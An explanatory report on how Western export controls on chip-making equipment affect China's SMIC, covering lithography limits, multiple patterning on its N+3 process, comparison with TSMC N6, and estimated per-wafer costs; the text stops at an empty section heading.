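# What restricting advanced chip-making equipment costs a chipmaker: yield, expense, speed and scale

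## How chips are printed, and which machines are withheld

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment is the machinery that turns discs of silicon into computer chips. Companies in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan make nearly all of the most advanced kinds, and since 2019 their governments have together withheld more and more of it from China. Chinese firms still make advanced chips, but SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, makes them on older machines and in more steps, and scraps more of them. How much the restrictions achieve depends largely on how much this raises expenses, slows production and reduces output.

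### From wafer to chip

Chipmakers begin with a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon, usually 300 mm across. They build many copies of the same chip on it and then saw the wafer apart. Each copy is called a die. Every die has billions of transistors (tiny electronic switches) at the bottom and layers of metal wiring above.

Each layer goes through much the same loop. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of metal or insulator, and another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography scanner then shines light through a mask, a plate carrying that layer's pattern. *Lithography principles*, by the Dutch scanner maker ASML, explains that the scanner's optics shrink the image onto the wafer, and the machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching tool removes the film where the resist is gone.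 After cleaning and inspection, the loop starts again with the next layer, which has to line up accurately with the one below, and engineers call that accuracy overlay.

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. The cost per working die is the cost of the processed wafer divided by the number of working dies. For example, if a processed wafer costs $10,000 and carries 100 dies, each working die costs $125 at 80% yield and $200 at 50%.

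The number of transistors that fit on a die depends on pitch, the distance from one line to the next identical line in a repeating pattern. Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small blocks of fixed height arranged in rows. The pitch of the transistor gates sets a cell's width, and the pitch of the wires that run across it largely sets its height. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, cut open a Kirin 9030 Pro, the Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on its N+3 process, and report its measurements in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*. The gate pitch is 57 nm. The wire pitch is 40 nm, and a cell is 5.7 wire pitches tall, or 228 nm. If both pitches were 80 nm and the layout were otherwise unchanged, each cell would take up 2.8 times the area.

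### What one exposure can print

Eighty nanometres is roughly where the older scanners stop. The smallest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure follows a rule that ASML calls the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, which equals the width of a line if lines and gaps are equally wide. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect and focus. Bigger lenses raise it but make the optics larger and heavier. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* puts the company's DUV (deep ultraviolet) optics at more than 1.2 metres tall and over a tonne. The last term, k1, accounts for everything else in the process. Engineers lower it by distorting the pattern on the mask so that it prints correctly on the wafer, and by adjusting the angles from which light strikes the mask. ASML's *Pushing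 k1 further* describes both methods.

Diffraction prevents k1 from falling below 0.25, however skilled the chipmaker. A mask of parallel lines splits the light into separate beams, and finer lines spread those beams further apart. The lens must catch at least two neighbouring beams to form lines on the wafer. On the scale opticians use, neighbouring beams are wavelength / pitch apart, and the lens opening is twice the numerical aperture wide. The pitch therefore cannot be smaller than wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture), which makes the smallest half-pitch 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture.

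The most capable DUV scanners are immersion machines, which use 193 nm light and hold a thin film of purified water between lens and wafer to help focus it. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but with water the best immersion scanners reach 1.35. With k1 at 0.28, about as low as a factory can comfortably go, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or 40 nm, which makes the pitch 80 nm. The Kirin chip supports this figure, since several of its middle wiring layers have pitches of 80 to 82 nm and, according to the STEEL Team and colleagues, designers on advanced processes place such layers right at the limit of a single DUV exposure.

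EUV (extreme ultraviolet) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Their standard aperture, 0.33, is much smaller than that of immersion DUV scanners, but the shorter wavelength more than makes up for it. At the same k1, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 11.5 nm, which gives a pitch of 23 nm. Factories don't run EUV that close to its limit, and they don't need to. The tightest wires on the N+3 chip have a pitch of 32.5 nm, which an EUV scanner could print in one exposure at a k1 of about 0.40. An immersion DUV scanner would need a k1 of 0.11 to print the same wires in one exposure, less than half the physical minimum.

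SMIC makes those wires anyway. It builds up one layer's pattern through several exposures or several rounds of deposition and etching, a practice called multiple patterning, and much of the penalty begins there. It has no alternative at this density for now. ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners, and as of September 2026 China had no access to them, according to Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

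### Why node names mislead

Chipmakers sell their processes under node names such as 7 nm, N6 or 18A, which once tracked a dimension on the chip but no longer do. SMIC's N+3 is a 7 nm-class process, but its tightest repeating patterns, the transistor fins and the lowest wires, have a pitch (the distance from one to the next) of about 32 nm. Intel's 18A is named for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm, but the lowest wires on the laptop processors Intel makes with it have a pitch of 36 nm. By wire pitch alone, SMIC's process is about 10% finer than Intel's.

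That comparison is misleading too, and the STEEL Team and colleagues, who put it in their title, call it cherry-picked. Intel has moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which frees space at the front, so the remaining wires can sit further apart without reducing density. N+3 has a lower transistor density, with about 113 million per square millimetre, 38% fewer than the densest version of 18A. Density is a better yardstick than a node name or any single pitch, though it doesn't measure how fast the transistors switch or how much power they draw.

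### Two comparisons

There are two sensible ways to put a number on what SMIC loses, and they give very different answers.

The same-density penalty is the extra cost of making a chip without the withheld tools, compared with an equally dense chip made with them. The natural comparison for SMIC's N+3 process is N6, a process of the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, which is free to buy EUV scanners and uses them for N6. Both processes have a gate pitch of 57 nm. Cells are 240 nm tall on N6 and 228 nm on N+3, and the densities are 107.7 and 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. N+3 takes more effort to make because its lowest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, which requires quadruple patterning, while those on N6 have a pitch of about 40 nm and require double patterning. The match is good but imperfect, because the N6 measurements come from a MediaTek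 chip for phones that cost around $100, with a die one-fifth the size of Huawei's, and the finest dimensions on both chips are based on a handful of cross-sections.

The gap to the frontier is the difference between the restricted maker's chips and the best chips made anywhere at the same time. N6 is several generations old, so matching it still leaves SMIC far behind. In tests that the STEEL Team and colleagues collected, the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as an Android flagship from three years earlier, and it is further behind in power efficiency. Part of the gap comes from SMIC's manufacturing process and part from Huawei's processor designs, which better machines at SMIC would not fix. The gap also keeps changing because TSMC and Intel continue to advance.

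People often confuse the frontier gap with the same-density penalty. The frontier gap overstates the effect of the missing machines alone, while the same-density penalty understates how far behind a Chinese buyer ends up.

### Who withholds what

Most of the measures require exporters to apply for a government licence rather than banning exports outright, so their practical effect depends on how often the government refuses.

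EUV scanners were the first machines to be restricted. Accounts usually date the restriction to 2019, when the Dutch government held back ASML's licence to ship one to China. Because this was an individual licensing decision rather than a new regulation, the date comes more from press accounts than from any official text. By June 2023, ASML was describing EUV sales as already restricted, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*.

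The United States greatly widened its export controls on 7 October 2022, when the first parts of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect. The Bureau is the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls. Exporters now needed a licence to send China a list of named chip-making tools. They also needed one to send any item under US export law, however ordinary, if they knew that a factory in China would use it to make advanced chips. American citizens and companies needed a licence to supply or service equipment at such a factory, even if it was made abroad. The Bureau reviews most of these applications with a presumption of denial, but it set a softer, case-by-case standard for factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or a close ally.

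Dutch controls on DUV followed on 1 September 2023. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the official gazette, the Staatscourant, requires a licence for exports to anywhere outside the European Union and does not name China. It includes the resolution formula, with the constant set at its physical minimum of 0.25. A 193 nm scanner needs a licence if the formula gives 45 nm or less and its overlay is 1.50 nm or better. Dry scanners are exempt because their aperture is at most 1, which gives 48 nm or more. An immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 meets the resolution condition, at 36 nm. The overlay condition then limits the rule to the newest immersion machines, which ASML identified as its NXT:2000i and later models. Overlay is a good thing to regulate because a factory that builds one layer in several passes has to line up each pass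 with the last.

Japan had already put immersion scanners and other advanced tools on its own control list, for all destinations, on 23 July 2023, according to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). This second big US rule took effect on 17 November 2023. It added many more tools and covered the somewhat older immersion scanners that the Dutch list had left out, those with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. US law normally reaches a foreign-made machine only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The rule cut that share to zero for these scanners when they were going to factories that make advanced logic chips, so a single American part was enough to bring them under US control. The only exception was for machines from a country that controls them itself.

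The Dutch government used that exception a year later. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), published on 6 September 2024 and in force the next day, extends the licence requirement to exactly the 1.50 to 2.40 nm band. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* reports that this returned the decision on ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i scanners to the Dutch government.

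The third US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect on 2 December 2024, and companies had to comply with its equipment lists by the end of that month. It extends US jurisdiction to certain tools made abroad with American technology or software, and to tools that contain chips made that way. It also restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new entries on the control list. Also on 2 December, the Bureau added 140 organisations to its Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Exporters need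 a licence to supply anyone on that list. Governments have since tightened the rules further, and Chinese firms have begun to build their own immersion scanners.

The control lists have more entries for the other steps in the loop than for scanners, which get most of the attention. The 2023 US rule has sixteen entries for deposition equipment alone. Many of these tools deposit the metal linings and fillings of the lowest wires and contacts, which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes as a bottleneck for transistor performance. The most precise method, atomic layer deposition, adds less than one layer of molecules at a time. Other entries cover machines that deposit carbon hard masks, which are films tough enough to hold a pattern while an etching tool cuts through the material beneath.

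Some of the etching tools on the list cut nearly vertical walls, while others cut sideways to hollow out the space around the channel in the newest type of transistor, where the gate wraps all the way round. The rule also covers epitaxy tools, which grow crystalline silicon or silicon-germanium, and annealing tools, which heat the wafer to repair defects in the crystal. It includes cleaning tools because, at these dimensions, a particle a few nanometres across can short-circuit a chip.

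The 2023 rule lists inspection machines that check EUV masks. The Dutch list has since gone further. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) covers systems that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers, and systems that measure overlay to within half a nanometre. A factory that adds steps needs such tools more than most, because its engineers use them to find which step is ruining the dies.

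Node names also caused problems for regulators. They could set measurable limits for scanners, but for factories they had to define which chips count as advanced. For logic chips, the Bureau used the label "16/14 nanometers or less" and also included any chip whose transistors are not flat. It later added notes explaining what a production technology node is.

### What the governments said they wanted

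The US aims were primarily military. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The bureau said it meant to "limit the PRC's ability to obtain semiconductor manufacturing capabilities" for such uses. It argued that controls on particular weapons programmes were not enough, because China deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military industry. By December 2024 the bureau was saying more directly that it wanted to impair China's capacity to make advanced chips, and it described Beijing's drive for an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry as part of the threat.

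The Dutch government made a broader and quieter case for its controls in the foreign trade minister's letter to parliament of 8 March 2023, *Wapenexportbeleid* (Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking, 2023). It wanted to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted military uses and weapons of mass destruction, to avoid unwanted long-term strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The last two aims are as much economic as military. The regulation that followed emphasised security, stating that uncontrolled export "has implications for public security interests, including international peace and stability" (translation by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2023). The minister would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, but it decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

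Both governments said their controls were narrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security described a "scalpel approach", and the Dutch expected only about 20 licence applications a year under their first list. Many companies that commented on the 2022 rule accepted its goal but argued that the United States, acting alone, would push foreign toolmakers to design American parts out of their machines, which would hurt American suppliers and leave China with the tools. The Bureau responded in 2023 with narrower definitions and more exemptions for allied firms. Its December 2024 rule addresses the problem through the machines' control chips, because a toolmaker can replace an American valve or pump far more easily than it can find a control chip made without American technology.

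## Multiple patterning: printing finer lines with older machines

A single DUV exposure reaches a pitch of 80 nm. To print wires 32.5 nm apart, SMIC uses multiple patterning methods that the whole industry relied on while it waited for EUV scanners, which arrived years late. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices*, TSMC was planning in 2016 to make its 7 nm chips with immersion scanners and multiple patterning, and to bring in EUV only at 5 nm. SMIC has had to push the same methods further.

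### Two exposures for one layer

The simplest method is litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. The factory prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm and etches them into a hard film that covers the layer to be patterned. It then strips off the resist, applies a new coat and prints a second set of lines, shifted by 40 nm to fall between the first ones. The second etch leaves lines at a pitch of 40 nm in the hard film, and a final etch copies them into the layer below.

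The weak point of LELE is overlay, the alignment between exposures. Suppose the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide. If the second exposure lands 3 nm too far to one side, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nm. A factory could add a third or fourth exposure to divide the pitch further, but each one adds its own alignment error. According to SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, engineers no longer favour LELE for going below half the printed pitch because they now have a better method.

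### Lines from sidewalls

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) gets twice as many lines out of a single exposure. It works like this:

1. The factory prints lines 80 nm apart and forms them in a temporary material. Engineers call these the core lines, or mandrels.
2. A deposition tool covers everything with a thin film of even thickness.
3. A plasma etches straight down until the film has gone from the tops of the core lines and from the floor between them. The film on the sides survives, because from above it is as deep as the core line is tall.
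4. Another etch removes the core lines and leaves the film alone. Two thin walls now stand where each core line stood.
5. A last etch copies the pattern of walls into the hard film below.

Each core line has a wall on both sides, so there are twice as many walls as core lines, and the walls are 40 nm apart. The position of each wall depends only on the edge of the core line and the thickness of the film, so the chipmaker doesn't have to align a second exposure with the first.

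Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) treats those walls as new core lines and repeats steps 2 to 4. The final lines are evenly spaced only if the core lines and films have the right widths. SMIC, for instance, makes N+3's transistor fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current, from a pattern that repeats every 128 nm. The first walls stand an even 64 nm apart only if the width of the core line and the thickness of the first film add up to 64 nm. The second walls stand 32 nm apart only if the two film thicknesses add up to 32 nm. For final lines 8 nm wide, a factory would need a second film of 8 nm, a first film of 24 nm and a core line of 40 nm. If the core line came out at 42 nm, the distances between the final lines would repeat as 34, 32, 30 and 32 nm, an error engineers call pitch walk.

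Pitch walk can be very small. SPIE's *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a trial in which SAQP reduced the pitch of an immersion pattern from 90 nm to 22.5 nm, with an average pitch walk of 0.5 nm. The researchers deposited both films, made of silicon dioxide, by atomic layer deposition. They etched the walls with a fluorine plasma, then removed the first core with oxygen and the second with chlorine. Line-width roughness fell from 4.2 nm after the exposure to about 1.2 nm after SAQP. Edge roughness fell less, from 2.9 to 2.2 nm, because both faces of a wall follow the same core edge, so the whole line bends wherever that edge does.

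### Why the lines need cutting

These methods produce long, unbroken, parallel lines, but a circuit needs short pieces of wire that start and stop where the designer puts them. The first exposure can't make the breaks because, near its resolution limit, the lens collects only two neighbouring beams from the mask. Two beams can only combine into plain stripes, so any other shape takes more exposures. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*, Michael Lercel of ASML says that "you are only doing lines" at a 38 nm pitch with immersion double patterning.

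So the factory cuts the lines afterwards. It coats the wafer with resist again, exposes it through a cut mask to open small windows, and etches away the pieces of line under them. Wires usually start as trenches that the factory later fills with metal, so it instead plugs each trench with a small block wherever a wire should stop.

A block has to close one trench without narrowing the next. *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL*, from the Belgian research centre imec, examines a wiring layer with a 32 nm pitch, almost the same as that of N+3's lowest wiring layer. Each block should end in the middle of a wall 16 nm wide, so it can miss by at most 8 nm in either direction. Overlay error and random variation in the resist used up about 6 nm of that margin, even though imec's engineers printed the blocks with an EUV scanner.

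One cut mask is rarely enough at such pitches, because closely spaced windows are subject to the same resolution limit as lines. SemiWiki's rule of thumb is that two breaks in the same wire can be as little as two pitches apart. At a 32 nm pitch that is 64 nm, too close for one immersion exposure, so the factory has to divide the breaks between two masks.

Dealing with misalignment may require even more masks. Factories can make neighbouring lines out of different materials, so that cutting one line does not damage those beside it. The cut windows can then be larger and less precisely placed, but SemiWiki notes that each material needs its own cuts. With two cut masks for each of two materials, the layer needs five masks in total, including the one that prints the core lines. At a 2023 conference, Chinese researchers considered using six masks for a single layer of a 5 nm process.

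### Counting the steps

The table lists the main steps that form plain lines in the hard film, before any cutting. The counts come from the descriptions above, and the finest pitches are practical limits.

| Route | Finest pitch | Exposures | Sidewall films | Etches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DUV exposure | about 80 nm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LELE | about 40 nm | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| SADP | about 40 nm | 1 | 1 | 3 |
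| SAQP | about 20 nm | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| One EUV exposure | 30 to 32 nm | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Real flows can be longer. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest describes an SAQP flow from the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron with one exposure, two film depositions and six etches, four with plasma and two with liquids. The scanner performs only one of these nine steps, so controls on deposition and etching tools matter as much to a factory like SMIC's as controls on scanners.

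Each cut mask then adds an exposure and at least one etch. For its 32 nm layer, imec assumed that a factory with only immersion scanners would need three block masks. By the table's counts, that route takes four exposures, two depositions and eight etches, while the simplest EUV route takes one exposure and one etch. Imec's engineers favoured a compromise that used SAQP for the lines and one EUV exposure for all the blocks.

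They expected a single EUV exposure to have great trouble with the tiny gaps between the ends of wires, so they had a reason not to rely on it. SemiWiki argues that EUV already needs a separate cut at a pitch of 40 nm, because the gaps have to be about 20 nm wide and an EUV scanner blurs each point over about 25 nm. If so, a fair comparison at 32 nm is four exposures with older machines against two with EUV.

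Below about 30 nm, owners of EUV scanners have to use multiple patterning too. imec's *EUV lithography weighing the options for future logic and memory applications* (2019) attributes this to random failures, which come from chance variations in how the resist absorbs light and become more serious as features shrink. One alternative imec explored uses four EUV masks for a single layer, two for the lines and two for the blocks. A newer type of EUV scanner, with an aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, may reduce the number of masks. In Semiconductor Digest's *Imec achieves new milestones in single patterning High NA EUV lithography* (2025), imec reports printing lines at a 20 nm pitch, with 13 nm gaps between their ends, in one exposure in the laboratory.

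In 2016, ASML estimated that making a whole chip on a 7 nm process would take 34 lithography steps with immersion scanners alone and 9 with EUV alone, Semiconductor Engineering reported. ASML was trying to sell EUV scanners at the time, and it was comparing two extremes. TSMC uses EUV for only some N6 layers, so the difference between N6 and N+3 must be smaller than 34 to 9.

### N+3 and N6, layer by layer

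The table shows what the STEEL Team and colleagues measured in the Huawei and MediaTek chips. Engineers number the metal layers upwards from M0, the layer just above the transistors.

| Layer | SMIC N+3 | Method on N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 30–32 nm | SAQP | 34 nm |
| M0 | 32.5 nm | SAQP | about 40 nm |
| M1 | 38 nm | SADP | 57 nm |
| M2 | 40 nm | SADP | about 40 nm |
| M3 | 44 nm | double patterning | about 40 nm |
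| M4–M6 | 80–82 nm | one exposure | varies with the design |

The team inferred the methods from the finished chip. The fin spacing in the processor cores alone would also fit a more complicated scheme, with core lines at two pitches. The team settled on a single 128 nm pattern after comparing the processor cores with a block of memory whose fins follow another sequence. In M0, the wire widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm, which is consistent with SAQP. The M0 trenches also narrow more towards the bottom than those in M1 or M2. Some narrowing is deliberate, because it helps copper fill the trench without leaving holes, but the team attributes the amount of narrowing in M0 to the tight pitch.

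M1 is about as fine as SADP can go. Its 38 nm pitch requires core lines at a 76 nm pitch, where k1 in the resolution formula is 0.266, just above its minimum of 0.25.

N6 needs no quadruple patterning in its metal layers. The cross-sections don't show which wavelength of light TSMC used for each layer, but Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* states that N6 has several EUV layers. N6's fins, at 34 nm, are too fine for DUV double patterning, so TSMC must use SAQP or EUV for them. Judging by line pitch alone, the extra difficulty of making N+3 compared with N6 is therefore mostly in M0 and M1.

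The finer M0 lets SMIC fit five M0 wires between the power lines of each N+3 cell, compared with four on N6, even though the N+3 cell is slightly shorter. The fins on N+3 are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6, and have squarer tops. Tall, narrow fins carry more current and give the gate better control over it, but they are harder to make.

The STEEL Team and colleagues calculated the density figures, 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6, with a standard formula. It takes the area of two common cells, a simple logic gate and a flip-flop (a cell that stores one bit), and weights them 60 to 40. The result shows how tightly designers can pack logic with each process, not the average density of a whole chip, which also has memory, wiring bottlenecks and empty space.

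### A 5 nm process or a 7 nm one?

SMIC had not published a roadmap that placed N+3 in any generation, so outsiders had to classify it themselves. In November 2025, just before Huawei's Mate 80 phones went on sale, *Kirin 9030* (Chen, 2025) relayed a press report that called the Kirin 9030 chip SMIC's first 5 nm-class phone processor. The report gave a density of roughly 125 million transistors per square millimetre and likened N+3 to Samsung's 5LPE process.

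TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyzes chips by taking them apart, disagreed a few weeks later. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes the process as a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7 nm class that is "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* therefore compares N+3 with improved 7 nm processes. TechInsights' later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which reconstructs the process step by step, repeats the finding.

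The later SemiAnalysis measurements support TechInsights. The measured density is about 9% below the figure in the press report and about 18% below what the STEEL Team and colleagues regard as equal to TSMC's N5. "Third-generation 7 nm" is the better description, although the "5 nm" label is easier to defend if the standard is Samsung's early 5 nm process.

N+3 is more than a minor revision of N+2, SMIC's previous process. The teardown shows that the gate pitch and the cell height each fell by about 9.5%, which makes a cell of the same layout 18% smaller. This contradicts Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*, which infers from TechInsights' wording that the transistors had barely shrunk and that nearly all the gains came from the wiring and clever layout. The same article quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, who expects significant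 yield problems from metal lines this tight. He based that forecast on the structure of the chip and had not seen SMIC's yield figures.

### Layout rules and density tricks

SAQP lines all run in one direction, whereas a single exposure lets a designer draw wires of many widths and turn corners. The widths and spacings of SAQP lines depend on two film thicknesses and one core width, so changing one line changes others. *Characterization and decomposition of self-aligned quadruple patterning friendly layout* (2012) turned these constraints into geometric rules for deciding whether SAQP can produce a given drawing. The masks also stop resembling the circuit. David Abercrombie of Mentor Graphics, a maker of chip-design software, explains that even SADP uses one mask for the core lines and another for the blocks, both quite unlike the masks that LELE designers know.

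A sidewall process also fills the whole area with lines, and some of the unwanted ones stay on the chip as dummy wires with no function. According to imec, avoiding them would reduce signal delay and power consumption in the wiring.

Cut masks need their own design rules. For ordinary wires, the rules specify how far apart the ends of two pieces of metal must be. When a cut creates those ends, the rules must specify how far apart the cuts are, separately for each cut mask. *AutoDRI* (2026), a paper on software that lays out cells automatically, describes a commercial process below 7 nm that applies cut rules to M0 and ordinary metal rules to M1 and M2. Earlier programs of this kind could not represent the cut rules because they had no variables for the cut masks.

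SMIC has proposed a way around SAQP's rigidity by combining it with LELE in one layer. The lithography blogger chentfred explains the method, which comes from a patent application first filed in October 2024, in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*. SAQP would make lines as little as 24 nm apart in the zones where density matters most. Elsewhere, LELE would print looser shapes, down to a pitch of 38 nm, with more freedom in their widths and gaps. The zones share masks. One mask, for example, prints trenches in the LELE zone and also marks places in the SAQP zone that the etch should spare. The mixed layer would take five masks, and chentfred estimates that SAQP alone could take just as many. The application doesn't prove that SMIC can manufacture this, and the looser zones would lose some density.

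N+3 gets much of its density from changes to the cells. Early fin transistors had three or four fins each. SMIC has reduced the number to two, which allows a shorter cell but lowers the current each transistor can supply. It has also moved the gate's electrical contact from over the insulation between transistors to directly above the working part of the gate. This placement, called contact over active gate, also makes the cell shorter.

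SMIC also places neighbouring cells closer together, isolating them with a gap of one gate pitch instead of the two used in older processes. But a transistor's behaviour then depends more on what lies next to it, which the design software has to model. Finally, SMIC fits three M1 wires into the width of every two gates. This makes it easier to connect the transistors inside a cell, and it requires an M1 pitch of 38 nm.

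SMIC's N+3 differs from TSMC's N6 in having a contact over the gate and extra M1 wires. Both processes use two-fin transistors and single gaps, so those two savings don't explain how SMIC caught up. TSMC reached nearly the same density with simpler cells, so better scanners would have spared SMIC some difficult work on the cells as well as the extra patterning.

### Towards N+4 and N+5

SMIC has not announced what follows N+3, but the STEEL Team and colleagues have projected two further processes from its dimensions.

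In this version of N+4, SMIC removes one of the five M0 wires, which shortens the cell from 228 to 198 nm. To fit the transistors into the shorter cell, SMIC would probably have to narrow the gap between the two types of transistor, as Intel and TSMC have already done. The gate pitch also falls, from 57 to 54 nm. Density reaches 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's N5.

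Shrinking the cell also makes the wiring above M0 harder to print. A shorter cell with the same number of M2 wires needs an M2 pitch of about 35 nm, which is too fine for SADP, so M2 would be the next metal layer to need SAQP. If SMIC keeps three M1 wires for every two gates, the M1 pitch falls to 36 nm and that layer probably needs SAQP too. If it switches to one wire per gate, as TSMC and Intel have done on their latest processes, the M1 pitch widens to 54 nm but the cells become harder to wire. N+4 would therefore have two or three metal layers with quadruple patterning, compared with one in N+3. The team considers each change plausible by itself but expects making them all together to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3 and to leave less room for error.

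According to chentfred, SAQP takes the fewest masks when a cell has an odd number of wires between its power lines. N+3 has five, but the projected N+4 would have four, so it may also need extra masks.

SMIC could limit the number of masks in other ways. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker that works closely with Huawei, has a patent on a variant of SAQP, which chentfred describes step by step in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*. The factory prints the core lines and forms the first walls as usual, but it cuts those walls before it deposits the second film. It then fills the trenches in the second film and uses a third mask to mark where the etch should stop. Three masks would be enough for wires 28 nm apart, one fewer than in the EUV scheme that imec explored, but only if every break falls on a fixed diagonal grid. Designers who want to vary the widths or spacings would have to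 keep the breaks further apart or accept more masks.

For N+5, the STEEL Team and colleagues assume that SMIC moves the power wiring and some of the transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. As on Intel's 18A, this would ease crowding on the front. M0 could relax slightly to about 34 nm, still within the range of SAQP, and M2 could relax too. The cell would shrink to 170 nm and the gate pitch to 53 nm. But SMIC would have to learn to thin the wafer, align patterns on the back with those on the front, and uncover the contacts from behind. Huawei has also begun to stack logic dies, which raises density without finer lines.

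Resolution would not stop SMIC at this point, because SAQP can in principle reach a pitch of 19 nm. Imec made lines at a 16 nm pitch with immersion scanners by doubling a 128 nm pattern three times, though it called the process flow extremely long and complex. N+5 would not need lines that fine. Its projected density is 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as the high-performance version of Intel's 18A.

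## What the extra steps add to the cost of a wafer

Chipmakers price a manufacturing step by its cost of ownership, which is the total cost of buying and running a machine divided by the number of wafers it processes. An expensive scanner can therefore be cheap per wafer if it is fast enough.

### The cost of one pass

For one trip through a scanner, the formula is:

cost per pass = scanner price / lifetime passes + mask price / wafers per mask + materials + energy + labour and maintenance + inspection

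lifetime passes = years in service × 8,760 hours × share of time in use × wafers per hour

A scanner's speed depends partly on the dose, the amount of light energy the resist needs. In *ASML Dilemma*, Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023) explain that finer features need a much higher dose, so the scanner has to slow down and each wafer bears more of the scanner's price. They say the newest EUV scanners cost more than $200 million each.

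The mask cost per wafer depends on how well a chip sells. For example, a $100,000 mask would add $10 to each wafer if the factory printed 10,000 wafers with it, and $1 if it printed 100,000. Multiple patterning needs more masks than EUV, but each EUV mask costs several times as much as a DUV mask.

The formula does not account for whether the chips work. Korczynski (2018), in *Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches*, calls this measure cost per wafer pass, which is the cost of ownership with all yield losses set to zero. It separates the expense of processing a wafer from the expense of scrapped dies.

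### One layer by several routes

N+3's lowest wires, at a pitch of about 32 nm, make a good test case. The best starting point for estimating their cost is a figure from Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, for one EUV loop (an exposure, an etch and the coating, cleaning and inspection that go with them). *EUV Requirements Halved?* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023) reports that the company put the equipment at about $350 million for every 100,000 wafers a month, and the running costs at about $70 per wafer. Spread over the 6 million wafers processed in five years, the equipment costs about $58 per wafer, which brings the whole loop to about $128. Applied Materials was launching a machine to replace some of these loops, so it had a reason to estimate high.

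Estimating the cost of an immersion loop takes more guesswork. Both kinds of scanner are assumed to last five years and work 80% of the time. An EUV scanner that costs $200 million and processes 150 wafers an hour then costs $38 per pass. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026) values the roughly 350 immersion scanners in China at more than $25 billion, or about $70 million each. ASML's Michael Lercel told Semiconductor Engineering that such machines process 275 wafers an hour, so each pass costs $7. The other equipment is assumed to cost the same in both loops, and an immersion loop is assumed to cost half as much to run.

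| Cost per wafer | EUV loop | Immersion loop |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | $38 | $7 |
| Other equipment | $20 | $20 |
| Running costs | $70 | $35 |
| Total | $128 | $62 |

SAQP also needs two rounds of sidewall formation. At an assumed $30 a round, the routes to a 32 nm layer compare as follows.

| Route | Calculation | Cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| SAQP, three immersion cuts | 4 × $62 + 2 × $30 | $308 |
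| SAQP, one EUV cut | $62 + 2 × $30 + $128 | $250 |
| EUV lines, one EUV cut | 2 × $128 | $256 |
| One EUV exposure | $128 | $128 |

Without EUV, the layer costs 2.4 times as much as it does with a single EUV exposure, but only 1.2 times as much as with two. The running costs are the least certain input. If an immersion loop costs as much to run as an EUV loop, the cost of the layer without EUV rises to $448. If it costs a third as much to run, the cost of the layer falls to about $260, almost the same as with two EUV exposures.

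The scanner accounts for only $7 of the $62 cost of an immersion loop, so most of the extra money goes on the etching, deposition, cleaning and materials that accompany each exposure.

### What the industry's cost models found

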